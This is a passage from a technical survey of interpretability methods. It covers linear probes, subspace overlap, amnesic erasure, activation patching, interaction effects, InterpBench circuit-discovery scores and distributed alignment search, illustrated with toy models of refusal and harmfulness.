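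In one architecture, the classifier predicted tense with 82.79 per cent accuracy on the network for which tense had been useless and 82.93 per cent on the comparison network. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The results were just as close for predicting whether the subject was singular and whether the object was. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy on tense fell to 63.07 and 63.75 per cent, still above chance and almost equal.

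This is a weaker example of an unused representation than it seems. A network that has seen only the past tense has had no reason to use tense or to ignore it, so its answers might change on present-tense sentences. A second experiment by Ravichander and colleagues avoids this problem. The network saw two strings of letters and had to judge whether both began with the same letter, a or b. A "c" was inserted at random into half the strings. The network answered every held-out example correctly, with the "c" again placed at random, so its answers did not depend on the "c". A classifier could still detect the "c" with 90.3 per cent accuracy, against 50.2 per cent for guessing. Even after the network was trained to hide the "c" from a second classifier, a newly trained one detected it at least 94.5 per cent of the time.

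Whether a model uses a feature has some effect on how well a probe can read it. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), which also controlled the relevance of each feature in synthetic data, found that training strengthens relevant features and partly suppresses irrelevant ones. But a partly suppressed feature can still be easy for a classifier to detect.

The early Pythia snapshots come close to a natural example of an unused representation. In the largest model, Xun measured how well the model's answer score separated the two values of the target variable, and the AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over training. At the start, the answers hardly tracked the variable, so they can't have depended on it much, but a probe could already read it almost perfectly.

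### Subspace overlap and its chance level

An overlap metric measures how far the property's subspace lies within the one that drives the behaviour. Let the k columns of P be an orthonormal basis for the property's subspace, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Let the m columns of Q be the same for the behaviour, in a stream of d dimensions. Then

overlap(P, Q) = ‖PᵀQ‖²_F / k

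The entries of PᵀQ are the dot products of each column of P with each column of Q, and the squared Frobenius norm ‖·‖²_F is the sum of their squares. The overlap is 1 if the property's subspace lies inside the behaviour's, and 0 if the two are at right angles. If both subspaces are single directions, it is the squared cosine of the angle between them. The overlap also depends on which subspace is the property's. If the property's subspace is one direction inside a ten-dimensional behaviour subspace, the overlap is 1, but swapping the two gives 0.1.

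Random subspaces also overlap a little. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in a random direction each of the d coordinates contributes 1/d on average. The share of the squared length inside an m-dimensional subspace is therefore m/d on average, which is 0.01 for m = 10 and d = 1,000. Averaging over k columns doesn't change this expected value.

An overlap of 0.1 would then be ten times the chance level, but that level assumes directions drawn evenly from the whole space. Real activations often vary mainly along a small share of the dimensions, and directions fitted to them tend to lie there too. If both subspaces fell at random within the same 50 dimensions, the expected overlap would be 10/50, or 0.2. A fairer baseline would be the overlap between subspaces fitted to the same activations for unrelated properties.

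**A probe's direction can overlap strongly with the direction that drives a behaviour, even when the behaviour doesn't use the property the probe was trained to detect.** Suppose the residual stream contains a number a that is 1 for harmful requests and a number b that is 1 for requests with an alarming word. The refusal score is 3b, so a has no effect on it. If every harmful training prompt contains an alarming word and no harmless one does, a probe for harmfulness points along the diagonal between a and b. Its overlap with the refusal direction, measured as squared cosine, is 0.5, compared with an average of 0.001 for a random direction in 1,000 dimensions.

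Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use a correlated feature even when the property's own features suffice for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Suppose the nearest examples have a value of +1 or −1 on the property's own feature. A probe that uses this feature alone has a margin of 1. If a correlated feature has the same values on those examples, weighting the two equally widens the margin to √2, about 1.41. The correlation only has to hold for the examples nearest the boundary, so it can be imperfect across the whole dataset.

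Subspace overlap can fail to distinguish the twin that uses harmfulness from the one that doesn't. On prompts that are either harmful with an alarming word or harmless without one, both twins refuse the same requests. A researcher who finds the refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for accepted prompts from the average for refused ones gets the same direction in both twins. The harmfulness direction is also the same in both, so the overlap is identical.

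**A used representation can show low overlap.** In the toy model with two copies of the harmfulness label, if the unused copy g takes the values 0 and 10 while the used copy f takes 0 and 1, a probe that maximises the margin points almost entirely along g. Its overlap with f is 1/101, about 0.01, even though refusals depend completely on harmfulness. Later layers can also move information to a new direction. For example, an MLP may read harmfulness along v and write its result at right angles to v. Comparing v with the direction from which the final layer reads refusal words will then show no overlap.

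### Erasure

Erasure intervenes on the model, which neither probes nor overlap do. In amnesic probing, the best-known version, a researcher trains a probe for the property, removes the information that the probe uses and runs the rest of the model. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the edited state is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

The metric is the drop in performance. One projection may leave traces that a new probe can find, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a new probe and projects again, often many times.

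The trouble is that w may be the wrong direction. Take the example with refusal score 3b again and remove the diagonal:

| Request | a, b | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming word | 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Harmful, no alarming word | 1, 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Harmless, alarming word | 0, 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Harmless, no alarming word | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores change, so by this metric refusal depended on harmfulness, which is false. The new score is 1.5(b − a), so the edit itself has created a dependence on harmfulness.

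Kumar and colleagues found both effects in trained classifiers. They built planted negatives by training each classifier on data in which the unwanted property had only one value, then removed that property with INLP. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the unwanted property was sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50 per cent (guessing) however strongly length correlated with the correct answer in the data given to INLP, though it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. In a sentence-comparison task with negation words as the unwanted property, accuracy fell to guessing at every level of correlation above zero. Under amnesic probing, all of these classifiers would count as using the unwanted property.

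Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. In the synthetic task, Kumar and colleagues could change a sentence's length directly and measure the effect on the prediction. In one setting, by the time INLP began to reduce accuracy, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any removal.

Some of the damage is specific to INLP, which can delete many dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with two methods that alter the representation less. Mean projection removes the direction between the average activations of the two classes, and LEACE makes the smallest change that stops a linear classifier from telling the classes apart. The study also removed random directions as a control. In two of three cases, this hurt the main task more than INLP did, so INLP's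 effect couldn't count as evidence of use. This problem did not occur with the other two methods.

Neither method solves the problem of correlated properties. If alarming words predict harmfulness, an edit that removes all linear information about harmfulness must also remove some information about alarming words. Researchers can balance the prompts used to fit the erasure, but only for the correlated properties they have thought of.

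### Completeness and selectivity

An erasure can fail by leaving some of the property behind or by changing something else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) scores the two failures separately. Completeness measures how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity measures how well it preserves other properties. Both scores come from validation probes, extra classifiers trained on separate data in which the properties are independent of each other.

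Let δ be the total variation distance between two probability distributions. For a property with two values, it is the difference between the probabilities that the distributions give to either value. For a property with n values:

- Completeness of a removal = 1 − [n/(n − 1)] × δ(prediction after, equal probabilities)
- Completeness of a replacement = 1 − δ(prediction after, intended value)
- Selectivity = 1 − δ(another property's prediction after, its prediction before)/M

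M is the largest possible change from the starting prediction, so selectivity ranges from 0 to 1. The intervention's reliability is the harmonic mean of its completeness and selectivity.

Suppose that after an attempt to erase harmfulness, the validation probe still gives a probability of 0.8 that a request is harmful. That is 0.3 from an even split, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If the predicted probability of an alarming word has also fallen from 0.9 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67, and reliability is 0.5.

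Canby and colleagues compared six interventions on BERT, using a subject-verb agreement task. In the last layer, INLP, which deletes the target property, had a completeness of only 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. AlterRep, which uses the same kind of classifiers to push the state towards the opposite value, had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. In layers 1 to 9, nonlinear methods that also push towards the opposite value were the most reliable. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a small Pythia model.

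INLP's low completeness may partly be due to a flaw in the measurement. Canby and colleagues point out that English has no sentence whose subject is neither singular nor plural, so the validation probes were never trained on a state with number removed. Canby and colleagues also found that more reliable interventions tended to reduce BERT's accuracy more, and took this as support for their scores. This pattern would be expected if BERT uses grammatical number for this task. On a planted negative, the pattern should reverse, because a perfect intervention would have no effect.

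On a planted model, the builder can score both criteria without relying only on validation probes. In a compiled model, the property has its own dimension, so completeness is how close that dimension comes to the intended value, and selectivity is how little all the other variables move. With the twins, the builder can also test both criteria through behaviour, by making exactly the same edit in each twin. Setting harmfulness to its midpoint should bring every refusal score in the harmfulness twin to 0. If harmful prompts still score 1 and harmless ones −1, instead of the original 2 and −2, half the effect remains. The same edit should not change the word twin's scores, so any change in them measures damage to the rest of the representation. This assumes that the twins have passed the earlier check with averages.

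### Evidence from ordinary models

Recent studies have compared probes with interventions in ordinary models. These models have no planted dependence to check against, so when the two measures disagree, researchers know that one is misleading but cannot always tell which.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches plus a summary token that produces the answer. They fine-tuned it to count one to ten objects with 100 per cent accuracy. They then copied states between images with different counts and trained linear probes to predict the count from the same states. In the middle layers, copying the state of an object patch could change the answer from 1 to 2, although probes on these patches predicted the count poorly. In the last layers, the probes were more than 90 per cent accurate, but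 copying the patches no longer changed the answer. Probes on the summary token were about 90 per cent accurate by the middle layers, yet copying it changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang report that these patterns held over 20 image pairs.

Last-layer patches from which a probe can read the count are a convincing case of information that is present but unused, because little computation remains that could use it. The middle-layer results are harder to interpret. The probe had to identify the exact count out of ten, while the intervention only had to move the answer towards the source image's count. With three objects, copying one patch raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to the correct 3. The probes may also have had too little data, since they were trained on three quarters of a 1,000-image dataset and each state has 768 numbers. Later layers may have overwritten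 the state copied into the summary token with fresh information from the patches.

Other studies have removed or added a probe's direction:

- *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 prompts on which a language model, Minerva-7B, gave a false answer although the true one was present internally. A probe separated true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77, but removing its direction restored none of the 25 true answers. Removing the direction of the false answer's token restored 11, so the failure wasn't because the answers were impossible to change.
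- Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, could read how far a robot had got with its task from the first layer of its control model (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Adding progress along the probe's direction did not move the robot's actions towards those of a later stage, and probes in the next layers didn't register the change. The same probe gave almost the same reading when the instruction named a different object, so it was probably tracking the scene and not progress on the requested task.
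- *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that probe directions had no special causal role, in models that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe direction that does affect behaviour. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively. A known truth direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and removing it changed 18.1 per cent of the answers. To test which parts of the direction affected the answers, they then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of 16,384 learned features.

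They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by the gradient of the answer. The top 16 of each ranking had only two features in common. That is far above the chance level of 0.02, but it leaves most of each list unmatched. They then removed sets of 16 features at a time:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
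| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe moved its reading more than three times as much as removing the features high on both rankings, but changed half as many answers. The probe-aligned features accounted for more of the activation's length (13.9 per cent against 5.7), so the size of the edit doesn't explain why fewer answers changed. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, which rules out a general breakdown of its output. However, a sparse autoencoder leaves most features at zero on any given input, so removing the 16 random features used as a control may change almost nothing. Random features matched for activity would be a better control.

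Alignment doesn't measure how strongly a feature is active, as in the toy example with copies of different sizes. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features by how much they contributed to the probe's reading, 16 of them had nearly the same effect as the whole direction. The probe therefore did contain useful information about what drives the answer, at least in one model, at one layer and with one autoencoder.

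Their results also show that the share of changed answers can be a poorly calibrated measure of coupling. As they removed more of the features high on both rankings, this share rose to 31 per cent at 96 features and then fell to 10 per cent at 126. The last features pushed the answer the other way, so removing them cancelled part of the earlier effect. Anyone relying on this measure would conclude that the larger set mattered less.

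## Does activation patching recover a planted dependence?

Probes and most erasure methods rely on a direction fitted to the activations, and that direction can track the wrong property. Activation patching does not need a fitted direction, because a researcher can copy the whole output of a component, such as an attention head or an MLP, from one run into another.

### The procedure and the recovery score

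Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure. Applied to refusal, it goes like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in harmfulness and in as little else as possible. The harmful request, which the model refuses, is the clean prompt. Its harmless counterpart is the corrupted prompt.
2. Choose a component and a token position.
3. Run the model on one prompt and save the component's activation.
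4. Run the model on the other prompt, overwrite the component's activation with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Compare the output with the model's unpatched output on each prompt.
6. Repeat for other components and for many pairs of prompts.

The copying can go in either direction. Restoring a component (denoising) means copying its clean activation into the corrupted run, which tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring the refusal back. Corrupting a component (noising) means copying its corrupted activation into the clean run, which tests whether the clean activation was necessary for the refusal.

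Researchers usually put the result on a scale between the two unpatched runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the refusal score is 2 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after the patch, recovery is 3/4. When the researcher corrupts a component instead of restoring it, the loss is 1 minus the fraction calculated the same way.

The twin models show how much the result of patching depends on the choice of prompts. Suppose a researcher restores the entire state at the layer and token where the builder planted the dependence. If the clean prompt is harmful and contains an alarming word, and the corrupted prompt is harmless and contains none, patching raises the refusal score from −2 to 2 in both twins. Recovery is 1 in both, so the test doesn't distinguish them.

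If neither prompt contains an alarming word, the two differ only in harmfulness. The patch then raises the logit difference by 4 in the harmfulness twin, by 2 in the graded model with c = 2, and by 0 in the word twin. These changes exactly match the planted strengths. The recovery score, however, is 1 in both of the first two models, because the patch restores the full difference between the prompts, and it is undefined (0/0) in the word twin. The raw change in the logit difference is therefore a more informative coupling metric than the recovery score.

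Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend the logit difference, because it is almost linear in the contributions to the residual stream. They warn that it can produce one kind of false positive. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like partial recovery. Looking at the two answers' logits separately helps to catch this.

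### OR gates and AND gates

In the first section's toy model with a backup, deleting f and inserting f gave opposite results. The same happens with components in general, and two planted gates show why. Components a and b are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. An OR gate outputs 1 if either component is 1, while an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are.

In the OR model, corrupting a alone changes nothing, because b is still 1. When both are corrupted, restoring a alone brings back the whole output. In the AND model, corrupting a alone removes the output, and when both are corrupted, restoring a alone does nothing, because b is still 0. The table adds three simpler rules for comparison.

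| Planted rule | Loss from corrupting a | Recovery from restoring a |
|---|---|---|
| a OR b | 0 | 1 |
| a AND b | 1 | 0 |
| a alone | 1 | 1 |
| Average of a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b alone (a unused) | 0 | 0 |

Corrupting components gives 0 for both the OR gate and the model that doesn't use a, while restoring them gives the same result for the AND gate and that model. Running both tests distinguishes all five rules. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same two gates and note that in real transformers, attention heads that work in series behave like an AND gate and redundant heads behave like an OR gate.

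Both tests together can still miss a dependence. Suppose three components are all 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the model refuses if at least two of them are 1. Corrupting any one component in the clean run leaves two at 1, so the model still refuses. Restoring any one in the corrupted run puts only one at 1, so the model still doesn't refuse. Every component scores 0 on both tests, although the three together fully determine whether the model refuses. To find this dependence, the researcher has to patch components in pairs, and GPT-2 small, with its 144 attention heads, has 10,296 pairs of heads. A testbed should include a rule like this, because the builder of a planted model knows which pairs to try.

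### Interaction effects

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analyse the gap between the two tests. In raw output units, they show that

loss from corrupting = gain from restoring + interaction

Writing Y for the output, the interaction is

Y(clean) − Y(clean, a corrupted) − Y(corrupted, a restored) + Y(corrupted)

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR gate and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the AND gate. A negative interaction means a component matters less when the rest of the model is in its clean state, and a positive one means it matters more. The interaction is 0 in the two-out-of-three model, so a zero doesn't rule out a joint dependence.

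The interaction is zero when the effects of the component and of everything that bypasses it add up. A transformer always has a bypass, because the residual stream carries information around every component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can be large only if the two prompts produce quite different activations and the later layers respond to them nonlinearly.

Compiled models rarely meet the second condition, because each operation reads only its own variables. In 99 of the 129 compiled programs in the InterpBench repository, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component or input pair. On those models, restoring and corrupting give the same result, so a metric that uses only one of them can score perfectly and still fail on an OR or AND gate, unless the builder plants such gates in the test models.

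Real models do have large interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every attention head in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, using 1,000 prompt pairs. Restoring one of the heads that copy the name to the output raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting that head lowered the difference by only 0.29. Restoring an earlier head, which helps to detect that a name has been repeated, raised the difference by only 0.02, but corrupting it lowered the difference by 1.08. Of the 144 heads, the first ranks 1st when heads are restored and 12th when they are corrupted, while the second ranks 19th and 2nd. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation between the two rankings of all heads was only 0.15.

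A negative interaction is not always a sign of a backup. Earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads for this task, four of which behave much like the main name-copying heads. All four had negative interactions, but three of them had about the same effect whether or not Vaidyanathan and colleagues also corrupted the main heads. Another of the eight had an interaction close to zero, yet the loss from corrupting it grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were also corrupted.

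In a second task, GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with a later year. Replacing one early MLP's output with its average lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and doing the same to the next MLP alone lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the two separate effects combined. Each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other, so patching them one at a time underestimates how much the model depends on the pair.

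### What a planted backup would show

In an OR gate, the redundant component is active all along, whereas in self-repair a later component changes what it does because an earlier one has been disrupted. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes this in the name task. When researchers remove the main name-copying heads, backup heads become active, and heads that normally push against the right name weaken.

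Some self-repair needs no backup. The same paper notes that earlier work traced part of self-repair to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. Suppose the stream has 4 units along the refusal direction, 3 of them from one head, and 3 units at right angles to it. Its length is 5, so the refusal score after rescaling is 4/5, or 0.8, of which the head contributes 0.6. Without the head, the length falls to about 3.16 and the score to 1/3.16, or about 0.32. The score drops by 0.48 instead of 0.6 only because the model divides what is left by a smaller number.

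*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) asks whether a component is irrelevant or important if the model compensates perfectly for its removal. The paper treats self-repair as a fairly minor problem for finding circuits, because repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when ablation understates their effects. Self-repair is a bigger problem for a coupling metric, which has to get the size of the effect right. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. The component would still be easy to find, but its measured effect would be less than a third of its direct contribution.

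On a planted model, the question has an answer. As an illustration, a builder could use the rule

refusal score = 3f + 3r × max(0, g − f)

Here f is the main copy of the harmfulness label, g is a second copy, and r is the strength of the backup. On ordinary prompts f equals g, so the backup term is 0. With r = 0.7, patching f gives these results:

| Test | Refusal score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Restore f in the harmless run | 0 to 3 | 3 |
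| Corrupt f in the harmful run | 3 to 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Corrupt f but hold the backup term at 0 | 3 to 0 | 3 |

The interaction is 0.9 − 3 = −2.1, which is −3r, so it measures the strength of the backup. The last row gives the coupling as defined in the first section, which holds everything else fixed and counts only the ordinary computation. A metric that gives 0.9 measures how much the refusal score falls without f, which is a legitimate quantity to measure but is different from the coupling.

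Holding the backup fixed also distinguishes self-repair from ordinary redundancy. With r = 1, the rule is equivalent to 3 × max(f, g), so restoring and corrupting f gives the same results whether the model has a backup that switches on or two copies that are always active. If the researcher holds the later backup term at its ordinary value while corrupting f, the loss is 3. In a model that takes the maximum of two active copies directly, the loss stays at 0 even if the researcher holds g at its ordinary value. The test requires knowing which component to hold, which is hard in a real model, though easy in a planted one.

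The later InterpBench models are unlikely to contain this case, because their training on random swaps of spare components discourages backups.

### How discovery methods scored on InterpBench

The comparison mentioned in the first section is the largest test of patching on models with known answers. In it, Gupta and colleagues used AUROC to score five circuit-discovery methods on the 16 main InterpBench models.

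ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) is the closest of the five to plain patching. It starts at the output and works backwards, intervening on one connection at a time and removing it if the output barely changes. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, and an edgewise version learns which connections to keep. Edge attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of patching each connection, and a variant with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points.

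ACDC and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients performed best, with edgewise subnetwork probing close behind. Ordinary subnetwork probing was clearly worse, and plain edge attribution patching was worst. The table compares each method with ACDC. The effect size is the chance that an AUROC drawn at random from ACDC's results is higher than one drawn from the other method's, so 0.5 means no difference.

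| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.91 |

Gupta and colleagues treat the difference between ACDC and edgewise subnetwork probing as significant. But there are ten pairwise comparisons among five methods, and a simple correction for that would require a p-value below 0.005. The effect size of 0.54 is also close to 0.5, the value expected by chance. The low rankings of the last two methods look more reliable.

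This is good evidence that direct interventions can find planted connections, but it is little evidence about whether they can find redundant ones. If ACDC corrupts one input of an OR gate, the output doesn't change, so it removes that connection. The other input then becomes necessary and stays in the circuit, so ACDC would find only half of the gate. InterpBench probably contains few such gates, since its models imitate compiled programs in which interactions are rare.

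Gupta and colleagues also checked whether circuit discovery works similarly on naturally trained models. They compared compiled, Strict IIT and naturally trained models on the same small tasks. They ran ACDC on each model at a range of thresholds, replaced everything it rejected with average activations, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across thresholds, the accuracy of the naturally trained models had an average correlation of 0.80 with that of the Strict IIT models and 0.57 with that of the compiled models.

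The check supports using these models instead of compiled ones, but it covers only one of the five methods and doesn't show that the methods would rank the same on ordinary models. Models trained with plain IIT had an even higher correlation of 0.86, although their spare components often affect the output. A model can therefore resemble an ordinary one on this measure without having trustworthy labels.

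### A score for a chosen set of prompts

A patching score is an average over prompt pairs chosen by the researcher, and choosing different pairs can change it a lot. In the name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues usually replaced all the names in the corrupted prompt, so that no name appeared twice. When they instead swapped the names, so that one still appeared twice, four heads that help detect repetition dropped out of the top 26, including one that had ranked second. Neither result is wrong, because the two sets of prompts test different properties.

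*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) requires the researcher to specify the distributions of inputs and interventions that a claim covers before running anything. The score is an average over those distributions, estimated from the runs. In one test, a small image classifier with half of one layer's units removed agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time when each remaining unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, and 69 per cent of the time when that chance was 50 per cent.

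Once the population is fixed, sampling error becomes an ordinary statistical problem. For scores between 0 and 1 and a number of prompt pairs n chosen in advance, a guaranteed 95 per cent interval extends on either side of the average by

√(ln(40) / 2n)

This margin is about 0.03 for 2,000 pairs. The guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, as people often do. Asiaee therefore uses intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest version widens the margin to 0.07 for 2,000 pairs. A second version narrows it to about 0.005 by using the fact that the scores often vary little.

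Asiaee applied both versions to circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small, restoring 3 to 13 heads. Average recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. For the largest circuit, the second version needed 102 prompt pairs to establish a recovery of at least 0.90, while the simplest needed 1,875.

Selecting the best of many components requires wider intervals. A researcher who tests all 144 heads and picks the highest score can simply divide the permitted error rate by 144. With 2,000 pairs per head, the margin then grows from 0.03 to about 0.047.

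Asiaee acknowledges that none of this shows that a precise score measures the right thing. Restoring only the three main name-copying heads gave a recovery of 0.964, but this doesn't show that the earlier heads are irrelevant, because the restored activations come from a clean run in which the earlier heads had already influenced them.

Asiaee's score also has a drawback for planted non-dependences, because it clips recovery to the range 0 to 1. Suppose patching an unused component gives a recovery of 0.1 or -0.1 with equal chance. The true average is 0, but clipping raises it to 0.05, and collecting more prompt pairs doesn't remove this error. A test for the absence of a dependence should therefore keep the negative values.

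Averages can hide variation between prompts too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of restoring each of the 26 heads in the known circuit for the name task. For 22 of them, the standard deviation across prompt pairs was larger than the size of the mean effect. The spread of the individual scores would show if a planted model's dependence is all or nothing on each topic and only looks partial on average.

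### Components that matter for everything

A component can also be important for refusal because it is important for almost everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for such components in five language models on six tasks, including addition, the name task and school science questions. For each prompt, they used two fast approximations to patching to select the top 10 per cent of attention heads and MLPs. A task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half of its prompts.

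These circuits were consistent. Under edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6 per cent of the components selected for a single prompt. But the circuits were hardly specific to the task. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did on average. With the second method, relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points.

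By contrast, removing circuits made of single MLP neurons hurt their own task far more than other tasks, but the neurons shared across prompts made up only about 4 per cent of those selected for any one prompt.

The choice of method also made a large difference. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Without a known answer, we can't tell which method was closer to the truth.

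Li and Subramani tested specificity by setting whole components to zero, and report the same conclusions when replacing them with averages. Both replacements remove everything that varies in a component, including anything other tasks use. Patching between prompts that differ only in harmfulness is more selective, because it leaves the rest of the component's content roughly unchanged. Even so, a researcher who measures how far refusal depends on an MLP should also test the same patch's effect on an unrelated behaviour. The transformers that Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained to perform several tasks with shared MLPs would suit this test, because the builder knows which tasks each MLP serves.

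## Can an intervention succeed through a pathway the model never uses?

Copying a whole component from one run into another also copies everything else that the component carries. To measure how far refusal depends on harmfulness, a researcher would rather copy only the representation of harmfulness, by patching a direction or a small subspace and leaving the rest of the state unchanged. Researchers usually find that subspace by searching for one that makes the patch work. But the patched state may be unlike any state that ordinary prompts produce. Later layers may then respond to it through a hidden pathway, meaning computation that stays inactive on natural inputs, so the patch can produce the expected behaviour even if refusal doesn't normally depend on that subspace.

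### How distributed alignment search works

For a single direction v of length 1, a patch changes only the part of the activation that lies along v:

h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

The swaps along v in the twin models used this formula, with a direction that the builder had chosen in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, finds the direction or subspace by training:

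1. The researcher writes a causal model and picks one of its variables V, a site in the network and a number of dimensions k.
2. A rotation matrix converts the activations at that site into new coordinates. The first k of them stand for V.
3. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies the k coordinates from the source into the base, reverses the rotation and lets the later layers compute as usual.
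4. The loss compares the output with what the causal model gives when V takes its value from the source.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the loss, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

This is essentially the loss from interchange intervention training, but with DAS the researcher leaves the network alone and changes the site.

The usual score is again interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the network's output matches the causal model's. In standard DAS, the researcher chooses k, the size of the subspace. Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns this size.

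A small network from Geiger and colleagues shows why a rotation can help. The network should answer "true" only when both its inputs are 1, and it has two hidden values:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, changing the first input, x₁, to its source value should produce "true". But copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false". The hidden values are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, the first coordinate equals x₁, and copying that coordinate makes h₁ + h₂ equal 1.88, so the network correctly answers "true".

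In trained networks too, searching for subspaces can work better than searching through groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (both equal or both unequal). DAS found subspaces for "the left pair is equal" and "the right pair is equal" with an IIA of up to 1.00, while searching through groups of neurons reached at most 0.60.

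A perfect IIA does not show what the subspace contains. In a version of BERT, DAS found a subspace with perfect IIA for the variable "the first word implies the second". A further search split this subspace into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace held the identities of the two words, and the network could compute the relation between them later.

### A network with three hidden units

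Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which a subspace patch gives the right answer through a unit that is normally silent. The network takes a number x, multiplies it by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden values, and combines these with the weights (0, 2, 1):

h = (x, 0, x)
y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The unit h₁ tracks the input, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it is disconnected from the output. The unit h₂ has an outgoing weight of 2 but is 0 on every input, so it is dormant. Only h₃ both tracks the input and passes it on.

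Suppose the base input is 1, which gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and the source input is 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). We patch along the direction midway between h₁ and h₂, which is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The base has a value of 1/√2 along v and the source has 5/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0).

| Copied from the source | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
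| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction midway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The midway patch has exactly the same effect as patching h₃, because h₁ differs between the two inputs and h₂ is connected to the output. This holds for any pair of inputs, so DAS run on h₁ and h₂ alone could find this direction and reach an IIA of 100 per cent.

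In the fourth row, copying both units in full leaves the output at 1, but copying only one direction within them raises it to 5. Whenever part of a component seems to matter more than the whole, the patch has separated values that normally change together.

### Removing the disconnected part

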